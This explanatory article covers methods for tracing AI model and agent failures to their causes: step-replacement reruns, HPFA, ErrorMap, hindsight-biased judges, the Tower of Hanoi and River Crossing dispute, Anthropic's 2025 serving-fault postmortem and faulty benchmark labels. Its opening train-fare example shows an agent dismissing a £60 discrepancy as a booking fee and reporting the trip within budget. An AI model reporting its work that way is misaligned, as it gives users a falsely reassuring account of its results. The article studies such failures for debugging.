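3. It multiplies 12 by £40 and gets £480.
4. It checks the booking site, which shows £540, and dismisses the difference as a booking fee.
5. It reports that the trip fits the budget.

A tester replaces one step at a time and lets the agent continue from there 20 times. As a control, the tester also keeps the original step and resamples only what follows it.

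| Step | Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same plan in other words | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 2 | Open this year's price list | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 3 | Redo the multiplication | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 4 | Look into the £60 difference | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 5 | Reword the report | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Steps 2 and 4 can both be repaired, and a tester who prefers the earlier one will blame step 2. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, step 4 is to blame because it was the check and could still have saved the run. Neither answer is wrong. The engineer who maintains the price lists needs to know about step 2, and the one who designs the checks about step 4.

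The verdict also depends on which replacement the tester tries. If the new step 2 had been another search that returned the same list, no rerun would have succeeded, and step 4 would have looked like the root cause. A tester could even "repair" step 5 by typing in the right answer. Zhu and colleagues require a replacement to have the same granularity as the original step, but it can still contain information that the agent never had.

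Then there is the number of reruns. Read literally, the definition makes step 1 the root cause here, since one rerun succeeded after the plan was reworded. The agent simply happened to open the right list that time. If that happens in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* reruns is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 23% for five reruns and 64% for twenty. With enough reruns, the definition will point to step 1 for almost any task that the agent can sometimes complete. The control column guards against this. Rewording the plan made no difference to the success rate, whereas replacing step 2 raised it by 90 points and replacing step 4 raised it by 75. Zhu and colleagues' definition includes no such comparison.

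### How HPFA searches for it

Testing every step this way takes a lot of compute, so HPFA (hypergraph-based paired failure attribution) aims to test fewer of them. It first runs a model on the same problem up to eight times, until there is one success and one failure to compare. A model then splits both runs into small steps, merges the steps they share and records which steps depend on which. The result is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several steps, as when a conclusion depends on three earlier results.

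The search starts at the successful run's answer and works backwards to a step that both runs share. It then tries repairs on the steps where the failed run branches off from that step. If a repair leads to success, the search stops. Otherwise, it moves further back.

This procedure doesn't quite match the definition, because a search that starts from the end may stop before it reaches the earliest repairable step. In the train example, the two runs might share the multiplication. The search would then repair step 4, succeed and never test step 2.

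Zhu and colleagues compared HPFA with AgentDebug, which uses a list of error types to search for the root cause, and with AgenTracer, a small model trained on replayed and planted failures. The table shows the share of failed runs in which repairing the step the method picked led to success within five rounds of attempts.

| Problems | AgentDebug | AgenTracer | HPFA without the hypergraph | HPFA |
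|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 30.9% | 27.3% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.6% | 46.2% | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| CoQA (questions with private details removed) | 20.4% | 22.2% | 42.6% | 53.7% |
| KodCode (coding) | 16.8% | 11.5% | 34.8% | 53.4% |
| MBPP (coding) | 5.8% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 23.0% |

On mathematics and CoQA, most of the improvement came from having a successful run to compare with. The hypergraph mattered more for coding. On GSM8K, where runs averaged only 8.2 steps, it made the results slightly worse.

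Some of these successes may be due to luck. For the mathematics and coding problems, Zhu and colleagues kept only ones that the model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so a new continuation could sometimes succeed even if the repair made no difference. They did not report how often runs succeeded when resumed with the original step unchanged. The ranking of the methods is probably sound, because all of them were tested the same way, but the percentages don't measure the share of root causes each method found.

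An engineer with a failed run may have no successful run to compare it with, so Zhu and colleagues used HPFA's results to train a model that reads a single run and identifies the faulty step. They tested it on all 500 MATH500 problems, with a second model rewriting each solution using the diagnosis. The rewrites corrected 69 wrong answers but made 42 right answers wrong. When the second model diagnosed its own solutions instead, the rewrites corrected 39 answers and made 27 wrong.

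### Sorting errors into categories

Other researchers want to know what kinds of errors a model makes across thousands of answers. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method, ErrorMap, in which a model assigns the error categories.

In the first stage, the judge receives a question and a response, and is told that the response is incorrect. It also gets a reference answer and up to three correct responses by other models, where these exist. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the response against each requirement with a quotation as evidence, and picks out the first major error. It then writes a short summary and a title for that error.

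In the second stage, a model groups the titles into categories, refines the categories batch by batch and assigns every title to one of them. The method produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 categories, from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common category was a missing required element (15.6%), followed by misreading the specification (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%).

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report three checks. A second model accepted 91.1% of the individual analyses. Given the assigned category and another picked at random, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. The 17 categories covered 95.2% of the failures. The random alternative makes the second check rather easy, since a model is unlikely to confuse a unit-conversion error with an unjustified refusal.

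A tougher check was to reword the judge's instructions and run the first stage again. The researchers compared 100 pairs of titles by hand. In 45 pairs, one title covered part of what the other did, and in 30 the titles differed only in how specific they were. In the other 25, the two titles named different errors. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the many ways to describe one error. That is reasonable, but it also means that a quarter of these diagnoses depended on how the request was worded.

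A label that never changed might still not name a cause. One problem was to find all positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite listed all three orders in its working but gave only one as its final answer. The judge labelled the error "Incomplete solution set", which is correct and would probably be correct every time, but doesn't explain why the model dropped the other two. The model may have treated the order as irrelevant, or it may tend to put a single solution in the answer box. Explicitly asking it for every ordered solution would help to distinguish these possibilities.

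The judge receives only the output, but its instructions call for a summary of the "reasoning weakness" that focuses on "model thinking" and not on technical execution. This encourages it to go further than the evidence allows. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that outputs give a partial view of what happens inside a model and that one mistake can have several underlying causes. Their categories are still useful for comparing models. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer calculation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a developer can act on that without knowing what caused any particular error.

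### Judges who know the ending

A judge model that is told the run failed is also writing an explanation after the fact. It has a failure to explain and instructions to find its cause, much like the PocketOS agent after its user complained. ErrorMap's judge may leave the diagnosis blank if it finds no error, but it starts from the assumption that there is one. If the reference answer is wrong, the judge will be looking for an error in a correct solution.

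Knowing the correct answer helped Chen and colleagues' judge, which named the right step in 30.3% of cases with the answer and 26.1% without it. But that knowledge can also make a sound step look like the mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' test, 42 right answers became wrong after a diagnosis, which suggests how this could happen, though the rewriting may have introduced some of those errors.

AFTraj removes some of the hindsight by showing the judge one turn at a time, so it has to flag a problem without seeing how the run ends. A developer could also mislabel some successful runs as failures and count how often the judge still assigns blame. If it does so about as often for successful runs as for failed ones, its verdicts on the failed ones are weak evidence of what went wrong.

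### When nobody can rerun the task

An agent's step can be harder to rerun than a mathematics problem, where everything the model used is in the text. The step may have overwritten a file, and unless the system saved a copy first, nobody can restore the conditions in which the agent acted. A website may have changed its prices since the original run. Some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, should not be repeated twenty times for a test.

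Saved replies from outside services solve part of the problem by letting a tester rebuild the run as far as the suspect step. Once that step changes, though, the agent may send a new request that has no saved reply. The steps that send such requests are also the ones that most need testing. In Chen and colleagues' collection of 220 failures, agents that browse the web, edit files or carry out other concrete operations received roughly half of the blame.

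A detailed record helps locate the faulty step even without reruns. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. On their benchmark, a judge that saw only the outputs identified the faulty step 17% of the time. Adding the inputs, prompts and system settings raised this to 30%, and also letting the judge rerun parts of the task raised it to 33%. In these tests, the fuller record improved accuracy more than the reruns did, although the reruns mostly tested a single step at a time.

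Some conclusions don't require running the model again. Naagarajan and Streif's replay only repeated recorded actions on a fresh copy of a database. This showed that a particular change had made the goal impossible to achieve, but not why the agent made that change. Reading the log is also enough to confirm a plain contradiction, such as the one between the £540 on the booking site and the £480 in the agent's total.

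Beyond that, the evidence often supports only a short list of possible causes. *AECG* (2026) instructs its judge to abstain if the log is incomplete, if the judge cannot locate the first deviation, or if several candidates are indistinguishable. Abstaining need not delay the repair. In the train example, an engineer who could not rerun anything would still see an outdated price list and an unexplained £60, and could fix both without deciding which one caused the error.

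## Failures caused by the test or the software around the model

In the train example, the fault was in the outdated price list, not in the agent that read it. An apparent failure can also come from the test used to grade the answer or from the software that runs the model. People who overlook these possibilities tend to blame a weakness in the model, and their explanation can be as plausible and as wrong as one that a model writes about itself.

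### Puzzles that models stopped solving

In June 2025, Apple researchers started a long argument about such a failure with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
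| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
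| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although most were well below their token limits. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping hardly changed where they failed. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, called the chances of such models reaching human-level general intelligence "truly remote", but conceded that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

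In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the test. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, where the researchers added pairs but kept a three-person boat. With that boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so models scored zero on those versions whatever they wrote.

Lawsen also objected to scoring the Tower of Hanoi by a complete list of moves. In one replication, a model had broken off its list "to avoid making this too long". At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the full list needs

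tokens ≈ 10 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which is 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out 13 disks but cannot explain failures at 8. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models had chosen to stop early. If that were the whole story, the moves they did write should have been correct. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 disks the first failure came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

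The revised version drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Its reply to critics attributes the River Crossing change to a shift in "puzzle dynamics" and does not mention that those puzzles had no solution.

Lawsen's other evidence was that several models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The program is a textbook exercise, so writing it shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves. Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's reply. The Decoder reports that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes, yet readers took it for a serious rebuttal. But the River Crossing fault was real, and Lawsen, not Claude, had found it.

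### Separating the explanations

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable River Crossing problems. The model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version takes 197 crossings but is easy, because two pairs can cross and one pair return until everyone is over. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, which can get at most three pairs across in total, although most of Apple's models had collapsed at three pairs.

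Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three were the hardest. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain this peak in difficulty partly by claiming that larger groups with the same boat have more solutions, but those groups have no solutions under the rule in their own paper.

In one Tower of Hanoi experiment, Gemini had to give only a fixed number of moves at a time, so no single reply had to be long. It still failed consistently from about 8 disks, which is good evidence that answer length was not the main problem. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled from as few as 4 disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rule. The model and the puzzle were the same, so the change in setup affected the number of disks at which it failed.

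Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the larger puzzles. But more disks also mean more moves, and more chances to slip. In an invented example, a model gets each move right with a fixed probability, however many disks there are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors, 99% per move | Chance of no errors, 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
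| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically zero | 2% |

The model with 99% accuracy per move seems to collapse at about 8 disks, although its accuracy per move has not changed. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, even though their paper includes the formula behind the table above. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in performance. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually.

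Real errors are less simple than the table assumes. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a fixed, independent chance of error per token fits the data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in a network's attention build up over a long text, and that the output goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, *r* for the amount of noise and *q* for the number of plausible directions an error can take. With *q* = 2 it reduces to

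accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in many cases but failed completely in one. A good fit also doesn't prove the mechanism, since a version in which the errors build up more slowly did about as well. It does show that accuracy can fall steeply without any sudden loss of reasoning.

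Some errors are concentrated at particular steps. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move per call, so the models had nothing to plan. With up to 12 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, and a vote among repeated answers can correct errors that rare. In the larger versions of Checker Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting cannot fix those steps, because the wrong move wins the vote. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never succeeded by voting alone. It solved the puzzle in 76% of runs when the researchers had it work out eight moves ahead at steps where its answers disagreed. The difficult steps differed between models, so the puzzle alone does not determine where errors occur.

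Apple's remaining finding is that these models, working without tools, made errors in long procedures even when they had the right method. This weakness is much narrower than an inability to reason, and software can compensate for much of it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into small steps and completes more than a million of them without an error. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models on deep circuit problems, which require many exact steps in sequence. Without tools, the models' accuracy collapsed on the deepest problems. All of those requests completed, so failed requests do not explain the collapse. The models were much more reliable when they could run code.

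Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools to measure the model's own reasoning, so the results with code don't refute their findings about it. But most of the models in this dispute are now old, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed don't show where current models would fail.

### Three faults in the service that ran Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had quietly switched to a cheaper version of the model that stored its numbers less precisely. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load. It traced the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time.

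| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers made unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler error disrupted the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August, with rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

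The first fault sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

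The second fault, caused by a server setting, put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. Early versions of Opus 4.6 also replied to English prompts with foreign-language text, but in that case the researchers found mistranslated training examples. Someone who saw only the output could easily have mistaken the server problem for a training problem.

The third fault was in the software that draws each token from the model's probabilities. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but with certain settings it returned completely wrong results. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "Lyon" 6% and "Nice" 4%. If the software loses "Paris", it picks "Lyon" 60% of the time and "Nice" 40%, so the user sees a wrong answer even though the model gave the right one the highest probability.

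Anthropic's own engineers had earlier given a partly wrong explanation. In December 2024 they noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different numerical precision, fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they believed they had found the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. Users who blamed reduced precision were therefore close to one of the real problems, but wrong about the motive.

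Claude could not have identified these causes when explaining its errors. A model cannot observe how a company distributes its traffic, and its activations do not record what a compiler later did to its probabilities. In the example, Claude would see "Lyon" in its own text and could only guess why it was there. At best, it might have recognised the word as out of place, as a model did with "bread" in Anthropic's introspection experiments.

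Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults too, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults may also have changed overall scores too little to stand out. If a fault lowers accuracy on affected requests from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points when 0.8% of requests are affected, and by 3.2 points when 16% are. Scores on a test of 1,000 questions typically vary by more than a point by chance. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, which would make a fault of the first kind easier to catch.

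The denial about demand is supported only by the company's word. The account of the faults is better supported, because it gives dates and a test case that reproduces the compiler error, and because engineers could observe what happened when they reversed the changes.

### Wrong labels, judges and tests

In other cases, the measurement is wrong even though the model's answer is right. Li and colleagues trained models to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1-mini score each description against a reference label. They then examined by hand 100 descriptions that had scored zero.

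| Reason for the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor reference label | 43.5% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |
| Feature active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| Other error by the explaining model | 27% |

One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but scored zero because the reference label described it as technical terms about computation.

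Li and colleagues emphasise that only the last group, 27.7% in their text, consists of genuine errors that nothing else explains. But they also count the rarely active features as errors by the explaining model, which brings that model's share of the failures to about 45%. By either count, more than half of the apparent failures came from the labels or the judge.

The paper suggests that automatic scores may understate how good the explaining model is. Its audit can't establish that, because it covered only scores of zero. Scores can also be too high, since a poor label can match a poor description, and the judge was told to choose the top score when unsure between the top two. Finding out whether the overall score is too high or too low would require auditing the high scores as well.

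Coding benchmarks have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report and runs tests on its fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. For example, a test could require an error message with wording that the bug report never specified. Faulty tests can lower scores, but models had also seen some of the problems in training, which can raise them.

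### What to check first

These cases suggest an order in which to investigate an apparent error.

1. Is it an error? Someone should solve the problem independently, confirm that it has a solution, and read the label or test that rejected the answer. If the label is wrong, experiments on the prompt will only reveal how to make the model give a wrong answer.
2. Does it recur? Repeating the identical request gives an error rate to compare later results with, though a small batch can easily miss a rare error.
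3. Does it depend on the surrounding software? The tester can send the same request to the same model through another server or provider, and check whether the output was complete, the documents arrived and the tools responded.
4. Why did the model make it? Only now is it worth editing the prompt, resampling the reasoning or examining activations.

The first check comes first because the others depend on its result, and it often takes the least work. The second and third are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's compiler error came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. An error that doesn't recur is therefore a reason to examine the software rather than stop investigating. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the compiler error on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change there anyway.
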